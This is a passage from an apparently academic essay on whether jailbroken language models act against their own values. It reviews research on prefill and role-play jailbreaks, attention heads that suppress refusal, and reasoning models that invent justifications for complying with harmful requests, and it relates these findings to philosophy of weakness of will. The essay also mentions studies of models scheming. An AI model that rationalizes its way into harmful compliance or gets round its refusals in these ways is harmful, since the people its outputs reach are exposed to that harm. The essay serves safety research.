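The tendency to continue an answer once begun can also favour refusal. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing a harmless safety question written in an unusual way. After the first few words of the refusal, the model wrongly described the question as a request for something dangerous. Chen and Lindsey traced this to pressure to finish the sentence as a refusal. When they suppressed the internal features associated with refusing, the model completed the sentence with the question's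 real, harmless topic. They present this result as preliminary, but it suggests that beginning an answer pushes the model to continue in the same way, whether it began by refusing or complying.

Deng and colleagues give the best case for the word "overpowered". During the attack, they removed *attention heads* from Llama-2-7B-chat one at a time. These heads are units that work in parallel within a layer's attention step, each drawing on earlier tokens in its own way. They called a head a safety head if removing it increased compliance, and a continuation head if removing it reduced compliance. On the collection where the attack worked best, removing three safety heads raised compliance from 58% to 75%, removing three continuation heads lowered it to 44%, and removing three random heads left it unchanged. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five cut compliance to 16%.

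Deng and colleagues also asked the models directly whether requests were harmful. Removing Llama-2's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89% to 52%. This suggests that heads that help Llama-2 recognize harm were also reducing its compliance during the attack. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the safety heads had no effect on its answers about harm, and strengthening them made it answer "No" more often, as a general push towards refusal would. The labels "safety" and "continuation" come from the heads' effects on compliance, so they are not independent evidence that the heads developed for two opposing jobs. But removing or strengthening the heads did change the outcome, as one would expect if two tendencies compete.

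These results seem to conflict with another of Kwon's, in which removing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect on refusal. But Kwon tested plain requests, and the model refused all of them, so a slightly weaker tendency to refuse might not have shown. With a forced opening, Llama-2 refuses some requests and answers others, so a small change can affect whether it refuses.

Kwon found something similar with a weaker opening. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and Kwon tested whether the refused requests had stronger harm readings. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The harm reading had an AUC of 0.63 at a middle layer and 0.72 at the best layer. Request length and the number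 of alarming words did no better than chance, at 0.50 to 0.54.

The higher figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of many layers. The sample is also small, and requests with higher harm readings may differ in topic or severity in ways that independently affect refusal. Still, the result is consistent with harm recognition keeping some influence on the answer when the opening leaves refusal possible. With the full-strength opening, nearly every request succeeds, so there is almost no variation for the harm reading to predict.

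"Passively continued" therefore better describes how the small Qwen models respond to a full-strength opening, although safety training leaves them with a small pull towards refusal. "Overpowered" fits better where refusal and compliance are closely balanced, as in Llama-2 or with the weaker opening. In either case, it remains unclear whether the pull towards refusal expresses anything like a judgment.

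### Role-play weakens the signal before the answer begins

In a role-play attack, the model writes the whole answer itself, including the first word. Chowdhury and colleagues tested four role-play framings on four open models with two collections of harmful requests. Average refusal rates ranged from 41% to 99% for the plain requests and from 0% to 10% under role-play.

To follow the harm signal, they measured the average difference between paired harmful and harmless requests. Both requests in a pair went into the same role-play, so most of its own effects should cancel out. Their score compares this difference with the one for plain requests:

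$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^{2}}$$

Here *r* is the harmful-minus-harmless difference for plain requests, *δ* is the same difference under role-play, and the dot product multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose *r* is (3, 4), whose squared length is 25. If *δ* is (2.4, 3.2), the score is (7.2 + 12.8)/25 = 0.8, so the difference is 80% as strong along its original direction. If *δ* is (1, 0), the score is 3/25 = 0.12.

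Chowdhury and colleagues call the score *harmfulness retention* when they compute it over the tokens of the request, and *refusal transfer* when they compute it over the tokens that introduce the answer. They calculated both for two groups of requests that the models had refused when plain. In one group the role-play removed the refusal, and in the other the refusal survived. These are the averages over the last quarter of the layers for one collection, AdvBench:

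| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Retention is about the same whether or not the model refuses, so the strength of the harm signal at the request barely predicts the outcome. Transfer is two to three times as high where the model still refuses. The second collection, HarmBench, shows the same pattern, with transfer scores of 0.35 to 0.40 where the model still refused and 0.17 to 0.25 where it stopped refusing.

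A low transfer score could mean that the harm signal has shrunk or that its direction has changed, and both happened at the start of the answer. There, the difference between harmful and harmless requests shrank to between 17% and 29% of its plain size, and its cosine with the original difference was only 0.35 to 0.53. At the request, the difference kept at least 88% of its size, with a cosine above 0.8. Shrinkage was a more consistent sign of a lost refusal than the change in direction.

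Some of the groups in which refusal survived had as few as two requests, so Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison using only role-plays with at least 20 surviving refusals, and measured both groups against one common reference. The gap in transfer remained in all three models. The scores are still group averages, so they can't be used to tell how much of the signal was present for any one request.

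The name "refusal transfer" also suggests more than the experiment established. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a difference between two positions and don't claim to have found the mechanism that carries information between them. Part of the difference arises because each hidden state in these models depends only on the text up to that point. Role-play text after a request therefore can't alter the request's hidden states, but it can alter those where the answer begins. Text before the request could have changed how the model represented it, so the high retention scores weren't guaranteed, unlike Kwon's unchanged harm reading.

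### What repair restores under role-play

If the weakened signal contributes to compliance, strengthening it should restore refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the role-play difference from the plain one and added the result to the hidden states just before the answer. At the best layer and strength, this addition brought refusal to 100% in Llama-3.1-8B for every role-play and both collections. The method was less reliable in Qwen3-14B, where the best repair raised refusal by about 99 and 100 percentage points for two role-plays but only 0.2 points for another.

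These figures are optimistic because the researchers built the repair from the same requests they tested it on, then reported the best setting. A stricter experiment used a related edit, computed from one set of requests and applied to another. This edit, which reversed the average effect of one part of the role-play, cut harmful compliance by 55 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 72 in Gemma-2-9B.

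It also made the models refuse harmless requests, raising refusal rates by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything doesn't show that harm recognition has regained its influence, since it may just make the model more likely to refuse any request. The harmless requests are also a rough test, because under one role-play about 82% of the unedited Gemma's answers to them were already repetitive, incoherent or off the subject.

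Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B responsible for the effect. They recorded the outputs of three attention heads on a prompt that lacked one part of the role-play, then inserted those outputs into a run that included it. Harmful compliance fell by 56 points, and swapping random groups of heads had no comparable effect. The reverse swap raised compliance by only 20 points, so these heads contribute substantially to the attack but don't account for all of it.

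It is still unclear what the heads respond to. One hypothesis was that they distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. Moving their outputs from one kind of prompt to the other changed compliance, but so did moving them between two wordings of the same instruction. Tests of whether later parts of the network depended on the selected ones were also inconclusive. The experiments identify places where an edit changes the answer, but they are far from tracing the harm signal from the request to a decision.

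### Where the signal survives inside the network

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examines whether the signal survives across layers instead of positions. It measures how strongly each attention head in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B contributes to the refusal direction just before the answer. The test used harmful requests that the models refused when asked plainly but answered under various attacks. Only 176 and 378 pairs of plain and attacked requests met this condition, out of about 10,000 attempts.

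Some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed strongly for plain harmful requests and much less under attack. Others, mainly in middle layers, contributed even more under attack. Yin and colleagues tested the early heads by suppressing these heads' contributions while the models read plain harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 84% in Llama-2, compared with 4% and 10% when they suppressed random heads. Losing the early heads' contributions is enough to prevent refusal, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

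Yin and colleagues think the activity of the middle-layer heads represents harm, and that attacks fail to erase this representation. A detector that uses a wider set of internal activations provides some support for this interpretation. On one benchmark of attacks, the detector scored 0.907 for Qwen-7B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.483, on a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms.

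The middle-layer heads are weaker evidence. When Yin and colleagues divided each head's activity among the tokens that produced it, the tokens of the harmful request contributed about equally to the early and middle-layer heads. The large difference came from the text of the attack, which lowered the early heads' activity and raised that of the middle-layer heads. So the middle-layer heads may be responding to the attack itself, perhaps because it looks suspicious, as much as to the harm in the request.

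This could also explain an apparent disagreement with Chowdhury and colleagues, who found that little of the harm signal remained at nearly the same position. Under attack, overall middle-layer activity in Yin and colleagues' models stayed at 56% and 72% of its level for plain harmful requests. Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the activity for a harmless request inside the same attack, but Yin and colleagues didn't. If the attack text itself produces much of the activity, subtraction would leave a much smaller signal. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different attacks and measures. Testing harmless requests inside Yin and colleagues' attacks could help check it.

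### Models that reason before answering

Most of these results come from models that start their answer immediately. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought first, so harm recognition has more chances to affect the answer but can also lose its influence at more points. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that fixing the text of the reasoning made the final decision much less variable. The first words also matter in models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, where small differences in the opening sentence the model wrote could determine whether it refused.

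*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a later point of failure. Scores from a probe for the intention to refuse dropped sharply at the last tokens before the final answer for harmful requests but not harmless ones, and the paper traced the drop to attention heads that work against refusal. This looks more like active suppression than anything in Kwon's experiments does. Reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model against role-play either. When Chowdhury and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-14B, harmful compliance on AdvBench fell only from 97% to 92%.

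### Two different failures

A forced opening and a role-play can produce the same harmful answer from models in different internal states. Just before the forced words, the harm reading is at full strength, and the model would refuse if it produced the next word itself. Someone else writes the opening instead, and the model continues it, mostly for the same reasons a base model would.

Under role-play, the model writes the whole answer itself, but the context has changed the effect of recognizing harm. By the time the model produces its first word, harmful and harmless requests differ little in the part of its processing where that difference would normally lead to a refusal. If either case resembles a person acting against their own values, the forced opening is more like coercion and the role-play is more like weakness of will.

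## The case for an overridden evaluative self

A model can act against its own values only if it has values and the act is its own. Philosophers have described several ways people fail to live by their values. Some of these descriptions assume very little about how a mind is built, so they are the best starting point for the override reading.

### What an agent values and what moves it

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), separated what a person values from what moves the person to act. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he places no value on injuring him. In Watson's terms, a person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations from which they judge what to do, all things considered, and their *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move them to act. The two systems agree when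 a person acts freely, but they would conflict if the player hit his opponent.

This distinction doesn't require either system to be conscious, or the two to occupy separate parts of a mind, so it carries over to language models fairly easily. The valuational system would be whatever produces the model's judgments about what it should do, and the motivational system would be whatever produces its next token. On the strongest version of the override reading, the two systems normally agree in a safety-trained model, which refuses because it judges that it should. A jailbreak makes them disagree, and the model writes an answer that it judges it should not write. Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on OLMo-3 gives this reading some support, because the model's refusals seemed to draw on a narrower signal than its moral verdicts did. Its judgments and behaviour may therefore have partly different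 sources even without a jailbreak.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse. Frankfurt contrasted this unwilling addict with a *wanton*, who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins. Both take the drug, and an observer who saw only the conflict between cravings couldn't tell them apart. Similarly, seeing a model's tendency to refuse lose to its tendency to continue doesn't show which of the two it resembles. Unless the model also has some attitude towards these tendencies, it is a wanton, and the tendency that lost doesn't count as the model's own side.

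Watson objected that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, so this doesn't explain why it should count as more the person's own than the others. He thought valuing something means judging it worth doing or having, which is different from wanting it. Watson's account suits the override reading better than Frankfurt's does, because there is some evidence that models judge right and wrong, and much less evidence that they have desires about their own tendencies.

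### Better judgment, resolutions and threats

Donald Davidson gave the standard definition of acting against one's better judgment in an essay of 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* sets it out, a person does this if they meet three conditions:

1. They act intentionally.
2. They believe that an alternative is open to them.
3. They judge that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

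Davidson found it puzzling that people act against their better judgment, because people who judge one option better normally want it more, and people normally do what they most want. He resolved the puzzle by distinguishing two judgments. A detective can think that all the evidence he has seen points to one suspect without yet concluding that the suspect is guilty. Similarly, on Davidson's account, a weak-willed person judges that all the reasons they have considered favour stopping, but never reaches the unqualified conclusion that stopping is better.

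Many later philosophers thought this left out the clearest cases. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

Richard Holton distinguished weakness of will from acting against one's own judgment about what is best. A *resolution*, in his sense, is an intention formed to resist temptations that a person expects to feel later. Suppose someone resolves on Monday to go running on Tuesday, but feels lazy on Tuesday and stays at home. Holton counts this as weakness of will because the person gave up the resolution too easily, whether or not they still think running would be best. The two phenomena often occur together, but *What in the world is weakness of will?*, which Holton later wrote with Joshua May,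 concludes from experiments that the ordinary concept matches neither account exactly.

Coercion differs from weakness of will in that a second person supplies the pressure. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint keeps all her values, and she usually doesn't act against her better judgment, because the gunman has left her no better option. The threat overrides what she would have done without it. A weak-willed person, by contrast, has a better option and knows it. Coercion and weakness of will are therefore less alike than their shared use as analogies suggests.

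*Value-deflationist self-control* (Koi, 2026) retells a case from Alfred Mele in which Bruce's friends press him to join a break-in. He goes along while still judging that he shouldn't, and then needs self-control to master his fear and see it through. Koi argues that self-control can serve any intention, including one that the agent thinks is wrong. Bruce carries out the break-in competently against his better judgment, so a fluent, well-organized harmful answer doesn't rule out the override reading, on which the model acts against its own values.

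### How well the jailbreaks fit

A forced opening is closest to someone else starting a letter in your name. The model doesn't produce the first words intentionally, so Davidson's first condition fails for that part of the answer. The model does write the rest, and Kwon's repairs suggest that it can still turn back, as a person who found the letter could stop. But Davidson's second condition requires the model to believe that it can turn back, and it could have the ability without the belief. The attack isn't coercion in the strict sense either, because the attacker gives the model no threat or other reason to comply. It resembles coercion only in that the pressure comes from outside.

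Role-play resembles acting. An actor who plays a poisoner isn't acting against her values, since nobody gets poisoned. But if she reads out a working recipe for poison, the performance doesn't excuse her, because the recipe also works off the stage. She might read it out of weakness, knowing that she shouldn't, or she might be so absorbed in the part that she never considers whether she should. Chowdhury and colleagues' results suggest that the model is like the absorbed actor, since the difference between harmful and harmless requests had largely faded by the time it began its answer.

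Persuasion fits the override reading worst, because a persuaded model doesn't act against its judgment about what to do. When persuasion lowers the model's harmfulness score, the model is like a deceived person who acts on their own values with the wrong facts. When the score stays high, the model may have accepted that the harm is worth it, as a persuaded person sometimes does.

Attacks that add a string of text found by a search procedure are a better fit than any of these. The string contains no argument or pretence, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments the models nearly always still scored the request as harmful when the attack succeeded. The nearest human parallel is probably a drug that loosens inhibitions. But we lack evidence that the model had any view about what to do, beyond registering that the request was harmful.

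### Models that write that a request is harmful

The best evidence for this view comes from reasoning models, some of which write in their chain of thought that a request is harmful and then comply.

In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for diagnosing harm recognition without refusal in role-play jailbreaks. They found models that recognized a safety risk in their reasoning and then complied. They interpreted this reasoning through the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of *moral disengagement*, which describes how people violate their own standards without condemning themselves. The main pattern was moral justification, in which a harmful act appears to serve a worthy purpose, followed by disregard of the consequences.

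Bandura's theory only partly supports the override reading. In his account, people normally keep to their standards because they expect to condemn themselves for breaking them, and a justification removes that restraint before they act. They still hold the standards but no longer see the act as violating them. Sam, by contrast, offers no justification. Qin and colleagues also found that role-play made models safer when the persona was benign and less safe when it was malicious. If a malicious persona overrides the model's values, it is odd that a benign one improves on them. A simpler explanation for both effects is that the model behaves as the character would.

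Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied compliance without any attack. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to open chat models and to versions that developers had trained further to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of them, and the reasoning versions to 60–95%. In a large minority of the harmful cases, and more than half in some models, the reasoning contained at least one sentence that argued for complying. For example, it might include an assumption that the user was a security professional or wanted material for a story, although nothing in the request suggested it.

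In more than 85% of these cases, the model also correctly wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful and illegal. When Yong and Bach added a question about whether each request was safe, the reasoning models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. A model that recognizes harm this reliably, writes that the request is harmful and then helps looks a lot like one acting against its better judgment.

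But Yong and Bach also measured how the hidden states of one model, s1.1-7B, changed when it wrote a sentence that argued for complying. They measured the change along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seems to the model. On average across 102 hand-checked cases, such a sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harmfulness score by 2.9. They then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer argued for complying, and the changes almost disappeared (−0.2 and 0.1). Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction back after the argument made the model refuse more often.

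So the model's assessment of the request had changed before it answered. A distinction by Alison McIntyre, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this result closely. A person who breaks a resolution may still believe that keeping it would have been best, or may decide that it wasn't best after all. McIntyre calls the second case rationalizing and thinks it is usually the worse of the two. Yong and Bach's models mostly seem to rationalize. The high accuracy on the separate safety question doesn't show otherwise, because they asked it straight after the request, before the model had produced the reasoning that changed its assessment.

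The change may have been only partial. In one example involving a website promoting hatred, the final answer began by calling the project illegal and unethical, then gave instructions for a supposedly educational mock version. The answer still contained some judgment against the request, alongside an excuse for ignoring it. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) reports the same general sequence, in which models recognize harmful intent and then override that judgment in later reasoning steps. If the later steps produce a new judgment, though, the models have changed their minds, and "override" is a misleading description.

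*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes something closer to an intention that gives way at the last moment. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score from its refusal probe rose during the reasoning, levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, then dropped sharply at the end. Disabling the 3% of attention heads that most suppressed refusal brought the success rate of harmful requests below 10%. Further training on just 700 examples, chosen for having the largest drops, cut the success rate on one collection from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in another. If such a small change can restore a readiness to refuse, that readiness was probably there already.

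In Holton's terms, the model seems to form a resolution while reasoning and abandon it when the time comes to act, but the probe can't quite support that description because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers came from everyday chat. It could therefore have learned to detect harm, an intention to refuse, or a mixture of the two. If it mainly detects harm, the drop shows a harm signal fading just before the answer, much as it does under role-play, and the model may never have intended to refuse. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusal more common. Further thought would normally strengthen a better judgment, so this too looks more like rationalizing.

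### A verdict or a mention

A written statement that a request is dangerous doesn't settle whether to help, and neither does a harm signal. In Davidson's scheme, the model would still have to weigh the harm against everything else and then conclude that it should refuse.

R. M. Hare held that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will do it if they can, so weakness of will in the ordinary sense is impossible. On this view, someone who says "I know I ought to stop" and carries on either can't stop or is using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean only that other people would say they ought to. Most philosophers think Hare went too far, and Sam's case suggests why. But the inverted-commas use is a serious possibility for a language model. When a model writes that a request violates guidelines, it reports someone else's verdict, learned from a great deal of text in which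 people call such requests wrong, and often from its developer's policies as well.

Researchers have begun to sort these cases. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful steps in reasoning, distinguishes speculating about a user's intent from settling on a charitable interpretation that justifies answering, and defines the second as motivated reasoning. The text can show that the model reached a convenient conclusion, but the motive has to be inferred. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in settings from chat to robot control, checked whether a model had flagged a hazard before an unsafe action or had mentioned it without treating it as a hazard. In one set of unsafe episodes, models had flagged the hazard in 90% and merely mentioned it in 6%. In another set, they had flagged it in 55%, merely mentioned it in 13%, and given no sign of it in 32%. Mentioning a hazard without flagging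 it was therefore uncommon in these tests, but a model can flag a hazard without deciding against the action.

### Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

Even an explicit verdict in the model's reasoning would matter little if the reasoning didn't affect the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues held the text of the reasoning fixed and showed that it does have some effect. Yong and Bach also cite earlier work in which reasoning models became substantially safer when researchers stopped them from reasoning.

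However, the text could have this effect simply by being in the context, as a forced opening does. Yong and Bach found that the sentences in which one model argued for complying could also jailbreak other models. So the effect of those sentences on the model that wrote them doesn't show that it was reasoning its way to a decision.

Other results suggest that the reasoning is only part of the cause. At the last token of a harmful request, before s1.1-7B had written anything, its hidden state already leaned strongly towards compliance, while that of the chat model it was trained from leaned strongly the other way. The arguments for complying may partly reflect a tendency the extra training had already produced. They also don't always lead to compliance. When Yong and Bach added examples of careful reasoning about safety to the training, the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests,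 yet about 37% of its safe answers followed reasoning containing an argument for complying.

The same doubt applies to the sentences that support the override reading. If an argument for complying can appear in the reasoning without affecting the answer, so can a statement that the request is wrong.

### Akrasia as a name for model failures

Some researchers call failures of this kind *akrasia*, the Greek philosophical term for acting against one's better judgment. In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) asked 11 leading models whether, all things considered, they thought that scheming (pretending to share people's goals while secretly pursuing others) was the best course of action. This question comes close to Davidson's third condition. All 11 models rejected scheming. Yang notes that many of them had behaved in ways consistent with scheming in other researchers' tests, and takes the contrast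 as a strong indication of akrasia.

The models gave their judgments about scheming in general, in a separate conversation. Akrasia requires acting against a judgment one holds at the time. Someone who says over dinner that lying is wrong and then lies at work the next day may be weak-willed, but they may also have changed their mind or failed to see that what they said at work was a lie.

Yang also built a benchmark of 132 mostly factual questions, on topics such as capital cities and multiplication. A model first answered each question in plain form. It then answered three variants: a reworded version, one that followed a distracting passage, and one with a "temptation", such as a claim that many people give a different answer. Yang counted only the questions the model first answered correctly, and tested each model under four ways of sampling its answers.

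| Model | Still correct when reworded | Still correct after distraction | Still correct under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |

The first two variations rule out random inconsistency and distraction as the main explanation, so the temptations did have an effect, which was fairly large in Llama. But the benchmark tests facts, not values. A model that changes its answer after hearing that many people disagree may be deferring to them or may have become less certain, and it could do either without acting against its own judgment. Yang calls the method preliminary and far too simple.

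In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) examines a related conflict between an agent's beliefs and its assessment of them. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief. In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly concludes that a program has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations of this kind are usually defective. The warning is wrong in this case, but the agent can't know that. It accepts the warning but keeps its belief.

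Agolli argues that an agent can get worse at telling good reasoning from bad if it always gives up a belief that conflicts with its self-assessment, because the process that keeps or drops its conclusions may use information that its self-assessment can't reach. A conflict between the two doesn't by itself show which one needs correcting.

The override reading assumes that the model's judgment against complying is its own and that compliance is foreign to it. But in humans, an action can reflect a person's values better than their judgment does. Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and can't bring himself to do it. Many philosophers think his sympathy was wiser than his judgment, and it may have been closer to what he really cared about. Refusal is the better outcome for a jailbroken model, but that doesn't make it the model's own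 preference.

Agolli also distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information that shapes its conclusions, and the information available to its self-assessment. Jailbreak experiments divide in roughly the same way. Probes find what a model contains, steering helps to show what it uses, and direct questions show what it can report. The override reading requires that, during the attack, the model contains, uses and can report a judgment against complying. Most experiments have tested only one or two of these conditions, usually for recognition of harm rather than a judgment against complying.

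### Whether the values are stable

Watson's squash player held his values before the match and will hold them after it. A model that opposes harm only in certain contexts has less claim to an evaluative self, even if its opposition is strong in those contexts.

Evidence on how far trained values carry over is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising others is a different task from acting well oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not in separate audits.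 The models seem to have learned something more general than a drilled response from the advice and the explanations.

Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because some kinds of training may generalize well while most don't. Proponents of the override reading therefore have to show stability for each model and each value, and can't assume it because a developer trained for it.

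*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) rated open models on how well they identified a harm and how much harmful guidance they gave. The share of cases in which a model clearly identified the harm and gave guidance anyway ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. Compliance also varied within a subject. In the study of labour abuses, it ranged from 0% on one topic to 84% on another.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models lack stable values. They might consistently regard trafficking as out of the question and surveillance as objectionable but permissible. In that case, a model that helps with surveillance acts in line with its overall judgment, and nothing has been overridden. If it judges both to be wrong but acts on only one of those judgments, its values may be stable but influence its behaviour inconsistently. A model's recognition of a harm doesn't show which is the case,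 because it doesn't show how much weight the model gives that harm.

Training can also change behaviour very quickly. In Yong and Bach's study, s1.1-7B started as a chat model that almost always refused harmful requests. It no longer did so after training on only about 1,000 examples of scientific reasoning and puzzles, and adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety was enough to bring refusal back. If so little training could erase the model's values, they would hardly count as a stable self. A defender of the override reading can reply that the training didn't erase them, since the model still classified nearly all of the requests as unsafe and changed only how it responded. That reply is better evidence that the model still recognises harm than that it still has its values, because caring about harm normally involves some readiness to act on it.

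### Whether anything is in conflict when the model acts

While he is drinking, Sam thinks it best to abstain. If he had thought so only that morning, or only when his friend asked, he would be forgetful or fickle, not acting against his own judgment. Most evidence that models "know better" comes from asking them at some time other than when they are complying with a harmful request.

*Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) took cases in which reasoning models had produced harmful content and showed the models the requests again, together with their own reasoning. The models could often identify the risk on this second look. The paper describes their awareness of safety as latent and often dormant while they write, so in those cases it can't have been overridden in a conflict with the harmful request.

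*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) gave phone-operating agents 144 harmful tasks and separately asked them to judge whether the same tasks were harmful. The agents carried out many tasks that they judged harmful when asked. In the two models that the study examined internally, safety-related neurons were substantially less active when the model was carrying out a harmful task than when it was judging one.

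*SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks that become harmful only because of some fact about a person. Agents recognized the harm when asked, and often noted it in their own reasoning, but they still went ahead. Agents that didn't reason first judged less reliably, saying to stop on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks but also on 38% to 44% of the matching harmless ones. *SEAM* also put the question to agents when they were about to confirm the action. They said to stop in 29% to 45% of cases when the crucial fact was on the screen, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it several screens earlier. In the second case, the agents seem to have lost track of the reason to stop. Having the fact on screen also cut harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points, so the judgment had some influence on action when it was present.

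*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve conflict, even when the model explicitly recognizes the harm. Reasoning models learn to understand a problem first and then solve it. A model may therefore note that a request is harmful as part of understanding it, and then move on to solving it. On this account, the model treats harm as one more feature of the problem and never considers whether to help.

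The clearest signs of a contest during an attack still come from the forced-opening experiments, where Deng and colleagues could tip Llama-2 toward answering or refusing by removing a few attention heads. These experiments show opposing tendencies, but a Frankfurtian wanton has those too. The override reading still lacks a model in Sam's position. Such a model would have to conclude in the first person, while under attack, that it should not answer. It would also have to reach the same conclusion in quite different settings, and that conclusion would have to be working against the answer while the model wrote it.

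## The case for dissociated knowledge

Plenty of evidence shows that models recognize harm, but very little shows that they conclude they should refuse. The dissociation reading has a simple explanation, which is that they recognize harm without drawing that conclusion. On this reading, a model learns from ordinary text which requests are harmful, and safety training then teaches it to refuse many of them without giving it any judgment about what it should do. A jailbreak only has to stop the model's knowledge of harm from affecting its answer.

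### Information that is not belief

Human minds also hold information that people don't believe in the ordinary sense. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the word *subdoxastic* for states that help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. Grammar is one of his examples. A speaker with no training in linguistics can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical but can't say how. The speaker's mind probably stores information about the grammar, but the speaker has access only to the resulting judgment. In another example, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found the retouched photograph more attractive but generally couldn't point to any difference. Their minds had registered the size of the pupils, though they had no belief about it.

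Stich thought two features set beliefs apart from states like these. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. Beliefs are also *inferentially integrated*, which means almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes a rule of grammar is correct and also believes the rule would prove Noam Chomsky wrong. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is wrong. A speaker whose mind merely stores the rule won't reach that conclusion, even after learning that the rule would prove Chomsky wrong, because the stored rule affects little beyond how the speaker understands and judges sentences.

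The harm signal looks rather like the stored rule. Its best-established effects are making a model refuse and changing the model's answer to a question about harm. A belief that a request is harmful should have many more effects. For example, combined with a belief that the user means to act tonight, it should lead to the belief that somebody is in danger tonight. Few experiments have looked for inferences like this, but Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3 found some isolation, since refusal made little use of the moral information behind the model's moral verdicts.

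The other feature, being able to report a belief, is harder for the dissociation reading to explain, because Yong and Bach's reasoning models nearly always called harmful requests unsafe when asked. Stich's discussion of the photographs suggests a reply. If someone had asked the men about the girl's pupils, some of them might have noticed the difference. Stich thought the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking someone for their mother's maiden name brings up a belief they already have. Asking a model about harm might similarly produce a judgment that didn't exist while the model was complying. This would fit the finding that the phone-operating agents' safety-related neurons were less active when the agents carried out a harmful task than when they judged one.

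As an exception, Stich thought people might accept a hidden state as a belief if some mechanism were actively blocking access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. A defender of the override reading could say that a jailbreak is such a mechanism. The evidence is mixed. Forced openings also steer base models, which suggests they don't depend on blocking anything. But *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* traced a late drop in refusal to attention heads that suppress it.

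A state can also have one of the two features without the other. A post on the Brains blog with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is conscious of a rule of grammar and judges it to be true but isn't disposed to draw conclusions from it. A model that correctly answers a question about harm, and then complies as if it hadn't, is in a similar position. Stich's features don't clearly settle whether it believes the request is harmful.

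### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for belief, designed for language models, whose internal states researchers can read and change directly. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein were interested in how a model might mark a sentence as true or false, so applying their conditions to the belief that a request is harmful extends their work.

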